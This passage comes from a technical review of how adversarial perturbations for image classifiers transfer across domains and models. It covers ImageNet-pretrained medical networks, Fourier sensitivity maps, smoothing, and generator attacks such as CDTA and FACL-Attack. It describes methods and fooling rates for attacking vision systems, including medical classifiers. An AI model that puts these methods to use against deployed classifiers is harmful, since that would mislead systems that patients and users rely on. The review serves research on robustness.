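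Sharing weights did not guarantee transfer. For ResNet-101, the strongest attack caused errors on 11% of house numbers and 15% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but on more than 76% of images in each of the other eight tasks. For ResNet-50, which had the same kind of pre-training, the reported figure for house numbers is 95%.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) extends this setting to vision transformers fine-tuned for classification, object detection and image segmentation. It covers full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small set of weights. With parameter-efficient methods, the attacker's copy and the target share most of their weights, so the attack is nearly white-box even though the attacker doesn't know the target's task. Results from such attacks are weak evidence about transfer between networks that don't share pretrained weights.

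### The same medical task with and without ImageNet weights

A controlled test compares networks with the same task, data and architecture but different starting weights. Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3, an ImageNet architecture, to classify skin lesions into seven classes, retinal scans into four, and chest X-rays as pneumonia or normal. They fine-tuned one set of networks from ImageNet weights for 50 passes through the data and trained another from random weights for 300. The two sets had nearly the same accuracy on retinal scans (95.5% and 95.3%) and X-rays (97.6% and 97.8%). On skin lesions, the networks trained from scratch reached 79.2%, compared with 87.7% for the fine-tuned networks.

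They then computed universal perturbations for each network from 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and for comparison from the medical training images. They set the size of a perturbation as a percentage of the average size of a picture in the collection. For the networks trained from scratch, they doubled it. The fooling rates, with the perturbation's size in brackets, were:

| Task | Fine-tuned, ImageNet photographs | From scratch, ImageNet photographs | From scratch, medical images | From scratch, random perturbation |
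|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | about 80% (4%) | 50.0% (8%) | 92.7% (8%) | 7.3% (8%) |
| Retinal scans | about 60% (8%) | 75.3% (16%) | 74.5% (16%) | 9.9% (16%) |
| Chest X-rays | about 50% (4%) | 22.2% (8%) | 45.9% (8%) | 0.4% (8%) |

For skin lesions and X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were harder to fool even with perturbations twice as large. For retinal scans, the larger perturbation alone could explain the higher fooling rate, so the comparison is inconclusive.

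Minagi and colleagues conclude that ImageNet weights create a security hole. Their X-ray results suggest that the weights made the classifier more fragile overall without making it especially sensitive to patterns from photographs, although a single task cannot establish this. Universal perturbations made from X-rays fooled the fine-tuned network on almost every picture at a size of 4%, but fooled the network trained from scratch on only 45.9% at 8%. Perturbations made from photographs were about half as effective in both networks, so the network trained from scratch was more resistant to both kinds.

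The fooling rate also depends on how the medical network labels photographs. The fine-tuned X-ray networks classified about 80% of ImageNet photographs as pneumonia, so a perturbation designed to change as many of those labels as possible pushed images towards "normal". Since half of the test X-rays were already normal, the fooling rate could not rise much above 50%. A network trained from scratch may label photographs differently, which would change the fooling rate for reasons unrelated to its filters.

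Minagi and colleagues also computed every perturbation with the target's own weights rather than a surrogate's, so they tested whether photographs can stand in for medical images, not whether perturbations transfer between networks.

### How much transfer remains without shared weights

In the networks trained from scratch, perturbations made from photographs reached 54% of the fooling rate of those made from medical images for skin lesions, 101% for retinal scans and 48% for X-rays. Their fooling rates were all far above those of random perturbations. These networks had never trained on a photograph, so photographs can yield a working perturbation without inherited weights. An attacker with only an ImageNet surrogate would lack the target's gradients and would probably do worse, so the 22% to 75% in the table is closer to a ceiling for this kind of attack than to an estimate. That range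 applies to the doubled perturbation sizes.

As a rough guess, about half of the effect, and possibly less, remains when the target has no weights inherited from ImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the small-picture classifiers lost about half as much accuracy as the specialised ones. In Minagi and colleagues' tests, training from scratch reduced the fooling rate by a little over a third for skin lesions and by more than half for X-rays, despite the larger perturbations. The first comparison assumes that the small-picture classifiers started from random weights, and it includes whatever damage random noise would have done. The second covers only three tasks and one architecture, and one of the three tasks gave no usable result.

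These experiments do not measure transfer between a surrogate and a target that were both trained from scratch, on different kinds of image. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes the robustness of fine-tuned models across attacks and datasets as not fully covered, and suggests testing how perturbations transfer between different fine-tuned models.

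## Which spatial frequencies networks are sensitive to

Two networks that share no weights could still fail on the same perturbation if both are highly sensitive to the same spatial frequencies. On this hypothesis, a perturbation made to fool a photograph classifier also fools an X-ray classifier because it is strongest at frequencies that disrupt both.

The gradient makes the idea exact. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at some image, v a small perturbation, and ĝ(k) and v̂(k) their Fourier components at frequency k. With a suitably scaled transform, the perturbation changes the loss by about

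$$g \cdot v = \sum_k \overline{\hat g(k)}\;\hat v(k)$$

A frequency contributes to the harm only if v and the gradient g both have large components there. Large components are not sufficient, because a wave in v that is a quarter of a cycle away from the matching wave in g adds nothing to the sum. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) bases its measure of a model's sensitivity on the Fourier transform of g.

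If the sensitivity to particular frequencies comes from the architecture, every convolutional network has it regardless of its training images, but if it comes from the dataset, only networks trained on domains where similar frequencies are useful share it.

### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how many errors a network makes when a single wave is added to its input, for one frequency after another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, start with a picture U of one regular wave, with i cycles in one direction and j in the other, and scale it to an overall length of 1. They then add it to a test image X:

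$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here v sets the overall length of the perturbation, and r is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each colour channel. They measure the error rate over many test images and use it to colour the cell at position (i, j) in the map, then repeat this for the next frequency. Since every perturbation has the same length, differences between cells come from the network, not from the perturbation's size.

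Yin and colleagues added waves of different spatial frequencies to test images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the waves had an L2 norm of 4 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Both networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, waves with a norm of 15.7 could push accuracy below 30%, and some with a norm of 24 pushed it below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

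These waves are much larger than the usual perturbation budget. If the length of 15.7 applies to each colour channel, as the description suggests, the typical change per pixel in a 224 by 224 image is 18 on the 0–255 scale, with peaks near 25. On CIFAR-10 the peaks are near 45. The maps therefore show which frequencies networks are vulnerable to, but not how much harm a wave does at a budget of 10.

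How a network is trained also affects which frequencies it is sensitive to. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on noisy images both made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. Perturbations computed on the standard network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, while those computed on the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low ones. This may explain why the perturbations of Naseer and colleagues fooled adversarially trained networks more often after smoothing, which removes high frequencies.

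Two disturbances can have the same strength at every frequency but differ in how their waves are arranged, so training a network on one may not protect it against the other. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network.

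### One wave against many networks

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, used a single wave as a universal perturbation. To choose it, they tried every frequency on a batch of images and kept the one that changed the most labels. This takes neither gradients nor a surrogate, only the target's answers. For ImageNet they averaged the heat maps of four networks and picked one wave for all of them. At a budget of 10, the fooling rates were:

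| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| One wave, every value pushed to +10 or −10 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

The wave changed about four times as many labels as the noise. If the noise was uniform, the wave's L2 norm was only about 1.2 times as large, so size does not explain the gap. The wave has two adjustable numbers, its frequency in each direction, but it did at least two-thirds as well as patterns optimised over 150,528 values.

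On ImageNet, the networks were sensitive to frequencies in the middle of the range and fairly robust to the highest ones. This is compatible with the ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues, which only covers frequencies up to 31 of a possible 112 cycles. The two sets of maps are easy to misread when compared by eye, because Yin and colleagues put the low frequencies in the centre and Tsuzuku and Sato put the high ones there.

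They then repeated the test on smaller pictures, this time choosing the best wave separately for each network and dataset. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothes, and MNIST of handwritten digits. The rate for random noise is in brackets:

| Dataset and budget | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 63.3% (5.0%) | 82.3% (8.1%) | 72.2% (6.8%) | 50.7% (5.4%) |
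| CIFAR-100, 10 | 83.4% (13.0%) | 93.7% (26.4%) | 95.8% (25.9%) | 72.3% (22.5%) |
| SVHN, 30 | 64.9% (3.1%) | 90.8% (5.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 50.5% (4.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 12.5% (5.4%) | 48.1% (11.4%) | 83.7% (8.3%) | 56.9% (12.6%) |
| MNIST, 30 | 0.4% (0.1%) | 90.2% (55.8%) | 0.1% (0.0%) | 0.2% (0.1%) |

Most of these networks are often fooled by at least one wave, but the networks trained on MNIST are a clear exception. The zeros for VGG on SVHN differ so much from the rest of the row that they may come from a fault in that network. Because the wave differs from cell to cell, the table doesn't show that a wave chosen on one dataset works on another, which cross-domain transfer requires.

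As a control for architecture, Tsuzuku and Sato also trained a multilayer perceptron, which has no sliding filters and connects every unit to every pixel, on the same small datasets. In most cases its heat map had no sensitive spots. Changing one pixel at a time by the full range of pixel values almost never fooled the convolutional networks, so their weakness is specific to patterns that extend across the picture.

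### Why convolution favours waves

A sliding filter turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, changing only its strength and position. This is because the output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the input, and shifted copies of a wave add up to a wave of the same frequency.

The vertical-edge filter from earlier, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, shows how the strength depends on the frequency. If vertical stripes form a smooth wave of strength A that repeats every p pixels, the filter's output is a wave of strength

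$$6A\,\left|\sin\frac{2\pi}{p}\right|$$

With A = 10, the output is 60 for stripes that repeat every four pixels, 42 for those that repeat every eight, and 0 for those that repeat every two. Each later layer multiplies the wave by its own factor for that frequency. The frequency with the largest product of factors disturbs the last layer most.

Tsuzuku and Sato prove that when convolutional layers are stacked without activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) and images wrap around at the edges, the directions the stack amplifies most can always be single waves, each with a fixed mix of colours. Normalisation layers and skip connections do not change the result, but layers that move their filters several pixels at a time mix a few frequencies together. Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof is only a guide to them. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that LeNet and DenseNet were more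 robust than the others because of max-pooling, a nonlinear step that keeps only the largest response in each small window.

The proof shows why the weak directions are waves but not which waves they are, because each factor depends on the filter's weights, which are learned in training. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 by 3 filters to respond to one wave, the filters also responded to waves of similar frequency, so two networks with small filters can share a weakness even if their sensitive frequencies are similar but not identical.

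Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that convolution with small filters favours high frequencies in particular. A filter only a few pixels wide responds to a broad range of frequencies, including high ones, for the same reason that a very short sound has no definite pitch. They prove, again for stacks without activation functions, that smaller filters shift more of the combined response to high frequencies.

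To test whether the bias affects learning, they hid a faint pattern in the CIFAR-10 pictures, different for each class, at low, medium or high frequencies. A network that picks up the pattern can classify almost perfectly. Networks without activation functions and without the hidden pattern reach only 35% to 41%. With it, those with three hidden layers reached:

| Design | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
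| Small filters that slide across the picture | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Sliding filters as wide as the picture | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small filters with separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the small sliding filters reliably found the medium- and high-frequency patterns. With one hidden layer, they reached just 50.0% and 53.6% on these patterns, so the bias grows with depth.

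On MNIST, however, the perturbations for the different designs had similar frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to MNIST's lack of useful high-frequency information, and conclude that the bias matters only in combination with suitable data. They also found that perturbations for vision transformers, which have almost no convolutions, contain more low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18. Even the best evidence for the architectural view therefore does not support its strict version, in which convolution alone determines the frequencies a network is sensitive to.

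### Which waves the data make useful

Networks' sensitivity to high frequencies may come from the dataset, because fine detail helps them classify. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely see. For some test pictures, a ResNet-18 labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly. Removing the high-frequency part from such a picture is therefore an adversarial perturbation, and a network that relies on that part cannot be both accurate and robust on the picture.

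Networks trained only on high frequencies do poorly on ordinary pictures. Networks that Wang, Wu and colleagues trained on the low-frequency parts of pictures scored 62% to 77% on ordinary test pictures, depending on how much the filter kept. Those trained on the high-frequency parts scored 20% at best and otherwise about 10%, which is chance. Yin and colleagues got above 50% on ImageNet from features that people can hardly see, but they filtered the test pictures the same way as the training pictures. High frequencies carry information about the label, but what a network learns from them alone may not work on a complete picture.

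CIFAR-10 is also unusual. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers came to believe adversarial perturbations are high-frequency because their experiments centred on CIFAR-10. The team measured how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affects the highest score of ResNet-18 networks. The influential frequencies were high on CIFAR-10 but low to middle on ImageNet and its smaller version TinyImageNet, even without adversarial training. VGG-16 networks showed the same pattern on each dataset.

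Maiya and colleagues trained networks on pictures with some frequencies deleted. Deleting 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequency range reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 2%, compared with about 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter mattered only on CIFAR-10. They conclude that adversarial perturbations are not inherently high- or low-frequency, and that their frequency depends on the dataset. Both architectures they tested use small sliding filters, so the experiments show that the dataset matters among convolutional networks but can't rule out an effect of convolution itself.

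Stronger evidence comes from changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measure the margin, which is the length of the smallest perturbation within a given frequency band that changes the network's prediction. A small margin means high sensitivity. They first tested the approach on artificial 100-dimensional data in which only one direction separated the two classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 for perturbations that could combine the other 99.

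On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were fairly even. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then flipped the images' frequencies, turning smooth shading into fine detail and vice versa, and trained new networks on the result. For MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. They would have stayed at the low frequencies if convolution determined which frequencies networks are sensitive to. The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so architecture may also have some effect.

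In another test, a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with the high frequencies removed became insensitive to high frequencies and still classified 89.7% of test pictures correctly. A network already trained on the full pictures also became insensitive to them after a few more passes through the filtered ones. Networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights may therefore lose an inherited sensitivity to certain frequencies if the new pictures contain nothing useful at those frequencies.

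Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, compared two datasets with pictures of the same size. Their CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high spatial frequencies, and their SVHN network mainly to low ones. The networks had different architectures, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But the pictures differ in the same way, with mostly low frequencies in SVHN and a spread over the range in CIFAR-10. A penalty that kept each network's outputs close to its outputs on blurred pictures also had different results on the two datasets. The best SVHN network still classified 41% of pictures correctly under attack, while no CIFAR-10 network classified any correctly.

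Findings on universal perturbations disagree. Tsuzuku and Sato examined Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks and found them strong at the low and middle frequencies to which the networks were sensitive. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites work in which high frequencies dominate the successful perturbations. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) use Fourier analysis to study universal perturbations and deep steganography, in which one network recovers a secret picture hidden in another. In both cases a network responds strongly to a change that people hardly see. They also built a less visible universal perturbation from high frequencies only.

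The disagreement may be partly about what "high" means. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a perturbation spread evenly across all frequencies is high-frequency compared with a photograph, and Yin and colleagues use the word in that relative sense. Finding an effective high-frequency perturbation also does not rule out an effective one at middle frequencies.

Later work mostly finds that both the dataset and the model matter. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on the dataset and on the model's bias towards some frequencies, and Krishnamachari and colleagues add the training method as a third factor. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still calls the findings on high and low frequencies contradictory.

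### Enlarging a 32-pixel picture

Resizing a picture changes its spatial frequencies in cycles per pixel but not in cycles per picture. For example, a 32-pixel-wide house number from SVHN might have strokes that repeat every four pixels, or eight cycles across the picture. Networks built for ImageNet usually need an input 224 pixels wide. When the picture is enlarged sevenfold to fit, the strokes still make eight cycles across it, but each cycle takes 28 pixels.

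A filter's input is only the pixels in its window, and within that window the strokes have become smooth shading. For a wave of strength 10, the vertical-edge filter's response falls from 60 to 13.

A 32-pixel-wide picture can hold waves of up to 16 cycles across its width. At 224 pixels, the limit is 112 cycles. If the picture is smoothly enlarged to that size, almost all of its content stays at 16 cycles or fewer in each direction, which covers about 2% of the available frequencies.

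Now take a perturbation made for photographs at 224 pixels, with stripes that repeat every four pixels, or 56 cycles across. There are two ways to apply it to the house number:

- **Enlarge the picture first, then add the perturbation.** The stripes reach the network at full strength, at more than three times the highest frequency in the enlarged picture. On the architectural view they should still work, since the edge filter responds to four-pixel stripes in any picture. On the dataset view they should fail if the network learned from enlarged pictures, because it never had a reason to use those frequencies.
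- **Shrink the perturbation to 32 pixels, then add it.** Each new pixel is the average of seven old columns. In stripes of +10, +10, −10, −10, four of the seven columns cancel and the other three add up to 10 or −10, so the average is 10/7, about 1.4. Shrinking has removed 86% of the perturbation's strength. A broad wave of eight cycles keeps about 90% of its strength.

The order of these steps can decide whether a perturbation seems to transfer, even when the network stays the same.

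The example also casts some doubt on the contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The highest frequency possible in CIFAR-10, 16 cycles, is in the lowest seventh of ImageNet's range, so "high" frequencies in CIFAR-10 and "low" frequencies in ImageNet could partly reflect similar features of objects shown at different sizes. Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, trained new networks on them, and report that the difference from CIFAR-10 remained, though they show this in heat maps without a numerical measure. The difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10, whose pictures are the same size, also suggests that scale is not the whole explanation.

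### What each view predicts for an unseen domain

On MNIST, the best wave for LeNet, VGG and DenseNet changed less than 1% of labels, even at a budget of 30. This counts against the architectural view, which holds that an attacker needs to know only that the target uses small sliding filters. On that view, a wave that fools ImageNet networks should fool a pneumonia detector or a bird classifier about as often.

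On the dataset view, the frequencies a target network is sensitive to depend mostly on its training images. If the labels of those images depend on smooth shading, the network should resist fine stripes, and a perturbation should transfer only where the useful frequencies of the two domains overlap. This would fit the weak transfer from X-rays to photographs if X-ray classifiers rely on different frequencies, but neither Naseer and colleagues nor Nakka and Salzmann tested whether they do. An attacker could estimate the overlap from sample images, although the strongest frequencies in an image are not always the ones that identify its class.

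The experiments best fit an explanation in which convolution makes networks vulnerable to waves and the training data largely determine which ones. If so, transfer should be strongest between convolutional networks trained on images with similar useful frequencies and similar sizes in pixels. A direct test would choose one wave using ImageNet networks, add it to X-rays, birds and house numbers, and compare its effect with that of noise of equal norm and of the best wave for each domain. Another test would be to filter a transferred perturbation one frequency band at a time.

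*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the dataset view. It studies a simple convolutional network that learns without labels by comparing images. The theory predicts which frequencies the network becomes sensitive to from the statistics of the images alone, and trained networks roughly match its predictions. The sensitive frequencies form a diamond for real images and a ring for artificial fractal images, with a radius that depends on how the fractals were generated. If most real image collections have similar statistics, the dataset view would predict some transfer between them even without shared labels or weights. The theory has not yet been connected to adversarial perturbations or to deep classifiers.

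Work on larger images is incomplete. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses Fourier heat maps on CIFAR-10 to compare full networks with pruned ones, which have had most of their weights removed. It leaves a systematic analysis of ImageNet images to future work.

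## What happens to transfer when frequency bands are changed

Researchers can test which waves in a transferred perturbation cause the network's errors by changing a frequency band and measuring transfer again. Sensitivity maps show only which waves a network reacts to. Researchers have smoothed the perturbation, trained networks on filtered images, and randomised some bands while training the generator. Some of these experiments test transfer between networks trained on the same images (cross-model transfer) and others test transfer between domains, and the results often differ.

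### Smoothing the generator's output

The generator attack in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* has a variant that passes the generator's raw output through a small Gaussian filter before clipping. The filter replaces each value with a weighted average over a 3 by 3 window. Along one direction the weights are about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, so vertical stripes that repeat every p pixels keep this fraction of their strength:

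$$0.45 + 0.55\cos\frac{2\pi}{p}$$

Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 96% of their strength, those that repeat every 8 keep 84%, and those that repeat every 4 keep 45%. The finest possible stripes, which repeat every 2 pixels, keep only 10%.

Clipping partly undoes the smoothing. If a photograph has the value 120 at some pixel and smoothing lowers the generator's output there from 200 to 160, clipping to a budget of 10 gives 130 either way. Clipping can also create new sharp edges, so smoothing weakens fine detail without removing it completely. Smoothing can also make the perturbation smaller overall, because more values fall within the budget before clipping.

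Naseer and colleagues trained generators against Inception-v3 and tested them on other ImageNet networks, so the following fooling rates measure cross-model transfer. The budget is 16, and each figure is an average over three networks:

| Generator's training images | Ordinary networks, unsmoothed | Ordinary networks, smoothed | Adversarially trained networks, unsmoothed | Adversarially trained networks, smoothed |
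|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 99.5% | 96.6% | 69.6% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 98.2% | 92.6% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

Smoothing lowered transfer by 3 to 6 points on ordinary networks and raised it by 12 to 25 points on adversarially trained ones. The smoothed comics results on adversarially trained networks are omitted because they are identical to those of a different attack in the same table, probably due to a copying error.

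The gain fits the earlier finding that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks are concentrated at low frequencies. It also fits the finding that the generator's patterns transferred best to adversarially trained networks early in the generator's training, when the patterns were smoother.

The gain from smoothing also depends on the budget. In a separate test on 5,000 images, smoothing the generator trained on paintings raised the error of the adversarially trained networks by a further 11 points at a budget of 16, but by only 2 points at 32. The unsmoothed attack had already added 71 points of error at 32, and the added error cannot exceed a network's clean accuracy, so there may have been little left to gain.

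### The same filter across domains

Zhang and colleagues applied the same attack, with and without smoothing, to targets from other domains. Their surrogates and generators learned from ImageNet, and the budget was 10. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, accuracy after attack was:

| Target domain | Clean | Unsmoothed attack | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 66.41% | 86.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 32.37% | 59.43% |
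| STL-10 | 77.59% | 72.91% | 73.38% |
| SVHN | 96.03% | 92.17% | 91.61% |
| Birds (average of three classifiers) | 86.91% | 67.73% | 67.43% |
| Cars (average of three) | 93.56% | 77.68% | 82.69% |
| Aircraft (average of three) | 92.07% | 64.42% | 70.85% |

On CIFAR-10, the unsmoothed attack lowered accuracy by 27 points and the smoothed one by 7, so about three-quarters of the damage depended on fine detail. Smoothing made little difference on SVHN. The dataset view predicts this pattern, since CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to high frequencies and SVHN networks mainly to low ones.

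But the SVHN result is weak evidence. The unsmoothed attack lowered the SVHN classifier's accuracy by only 4 points, which random noise of the same size might also do, so there was little transfer for smoothing to remove. The same applies to STL-10. A better test on SVHN would use an attack that does substantial damage before smoothing.

Image size also matters. Stripes that repeat every four pixels make 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and 112 across a bird photograph 448 pixels wide. The filter halves the strength of the stripes in both, but in the CIFAR-10 image they are as coarse as the parts of an object, while in the bird photograph they are a very fine texture.

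The effect of smoothing also depends on the surrogate. Smoothing made no difference to the bird classifiers when the surrogate was VGG-16, but with ResNet-152 it raised their average accuracy from 50.6% to 61.2%. The targets were the same, so the difference comes from the patterns that the two generators learned.

Zhang and colleagues also measured cross-model transfer and found that, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, smoothing raised the average accuracy of six other ImageNet networks from 37.3% to 49.6%. Naseer and colleagues found a smaller loss of transfer for ordinary networks, probably because their attack was already fooling nearly every image at its budget of 16.

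### Smoothing the gradient

Smoothing can also be applied to the gradient in attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each picture. DIM, one such attack, takes repeated gradient steps and randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step. TI-DIM adds a Gaussian filter that smooths the gradient before the attack takes the gradient's sign. Every pixel value still moves by a full step, so the smoothing changes the pattern without making the steps smaller.

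Naseer and colleagues report that, with an Inception-v3 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, smoothing the gradient raised cross-model transfer to ordinary networks only from 66.7% to 67.9% on average. For adversarially trained networks, it raised transfer from 20.5% to 43.8%.

Across domains the effect can be large. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *CDTA*, a paper from 2023, tested both attacks and several generators on four image collections, with four target networks for each. The average success rates were:

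| Target images | DIM | TI-DIM | Zhang and colleagues, attention variant | Naseer and colleagues | CDTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 38.5% | 70.3% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| Flowers | 17.5% | 15.6% | 19.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Birds | 22.3% | 49.5% | 41.3% | 57.4% | 81.7% |
| Food | 50.7% | 73.3% | 83.5% | 88.5% | 94.3% |

Smoothing the gradient raised cross-domain success by 23 to 32 points on three collections and lowered it slightly on flowers, but smoothing the generator's output on CIFAR-10 removed most of the transfer. The two experiments differ in the attack, the target images and where the filter acts, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together, they show that smoothing does not always weaken transfer between ordinary networks.

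The 2019 attack beats the 2022 one on all four collections in the table, but the 2022 attack did much better in the tests on birds, cars and aircraft described earlier. One attack's advantage over another may therefore hold only for particular targets.

### A surrogate that learns without fine detail

CDTA, short for Cross-Domain Transfer-Based Attack, changes the frequencies that the surrogate sees during its own training. Li and colleagues train a feature extractor without labels, so that it does not specialise in one set of classes. They make two randomly altered versions of each picture, x₁ and x₂, by cropping, flipping and blurring, and train the network to give both versions similar outputs. If h is the feature extractor, p a small extra network, and d the cosine similarity, training maximises

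$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[d\big(p(h(x_1)),\,h(x_2)\big) + d\big(p(h(x_2)),\,h(x_1)\big)\Big]$$

with the second output in each pair held constant.

The training is "spectral" because an extra layer in front of the network takes the Fourier transform of each image, deletes the high frequencies and rebuilds the image from the rest. Li and colleagues argue that this removes detail but keeps the image's structure and meaning. They remove the layer after training. They also leave out colour alterations, such as conversion to grey, because strong ones unbalance what the network learns.

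The attack then computes a perturbation δ for each target picture that maximises

$$\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert} \;-\; \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x+\delta)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x+\delta)\rVert}$$

where h_l is the output of layer l. Dividing by the size of the clean response puts the layers on an equal footing. A change of 10 in a layer whose response has length 100 counts as much as a change of 1 in a layer whose response has length 10. At every step a 15 by 15 Gaussian filter smooths the update after the sign has been taken, which suppresses high frequencies in the perturbation too.

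CDTA beat the 2019 generator, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, by 11.45 points on average. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from removing high frequencies, because the method also drops labels, disrupts several layers at once, smooths the perturbation and transforms the picture at each step. Li and colleagues report that standard contrastive training gave mediocre results, so their changes to the training helped, but those changes include the choice of alterations as well as the frequency filter.

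### Networks trained on one band

A more controlled experiment keeps the dataset fixed and changes only the frequencies a network trains on. Bernhard and colleagues trained networks on images with either the high or the low frequencies removed, then measured transfer to and from a regular network trained on the full images. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and Small ImageNet, a set of 224-pixel photographs that they sorted into ten broad classes. The attack was DIM with 40 steps and a budget of about 8. The surrogate and target were always trained on the same dataset, so the results concern cross-model transfer.

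Each network trained on filtered pictures has the same filter in front of it when it is tested. If F is the filter and M the network behind it, the gradient for an unfiltered picture x is

$$\nabla_x L\big(M(Fx)\big) = F^{\top}\,\nabla_{z} L\big(M(z)\big), \qquad z = Fx$$

The filter removes the same frequencies from the gradient as from the image. A perturbation computed on a network that receives only high frequencies will therefore be mostly high-frequency, although taking the gradient's sign reintroduces some lower frequencies.

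Transfer was uneven between the two directions:

- **From the regular network to networks trained on high frequencies,** perturbations worked well however strict the filter. The targets kept an accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet.
- **From networks trained on high frequencies to the regular network,** transfer fell as the filter became stricter.
- **Between the regular network and networks trained on low frequencies,** transfer fell in both directions as the filter became stricter.

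The asymmetry probably arises because the regular network's perturbations cover the whole range of frequencies, so a useful part gets through a filter that keeps only the high ones. In the other direction, the perturbation has little strength at the lower frequencies that the regular network also uses. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that a perturbation must use a wide range of frequencies to be effective.

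On Small ImageNet, transfer to the regular network was already poor when the filter deleted only the lowest frequencies, up to about 5 cycles across the picture. These frequencies fill a 10 by 10 square of the 224 by 224 Fourier components, or 0.2% of them.

Two papers cite the same study of low-frequency perturbations, by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), for points that seem to conflict. Bernhard and colleagues cite it as evidence that such perturbations fool adversarially trained ImageNet networks in fewer steps than usual attacks. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, cite it as evidence that low-frequency perturbations transfer less well between models. Both can be true if low frequencies work better against defended targets and a wider range works better against undefended ones, as the smoothing results of Naseer and colleagues also suggest.

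### Randomising bands while the generator trains

FACL-Attack assumes that middle frequencies carry information common to all domains, while low and high frequencies vary between domains. Yang and colleagues took this idea from research on making classifiers work in new domains. They start from the basic attack of Zhang and colleagues and change the generator's training in two ways.

The first change randomises the training pictures with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. For a row of N pixels with values xₙ, the strength of wave k is

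$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2N}\right)$$

Wave k makes k/2 cycles across the row. Yang and colleagues set the limits of the middle band at 7 and 112 for images 224 pixels wide, so along one direction the band runs from 3.5 to 56 cycles. Its waves repeat every 64 pixels at the low end and every 4 pixels at the high end.

For half the pictures in each batch, they add Gaussian noise ξ with a standard deviation of 8, apply the transform φ, multiply the result by a mask M and transform back:

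$$T(x) = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(x+\xi)\odot M\big)$$

In the middle band the mask is 1. In the low and high bands, each entry is a random number between 0.99 and 1.01.

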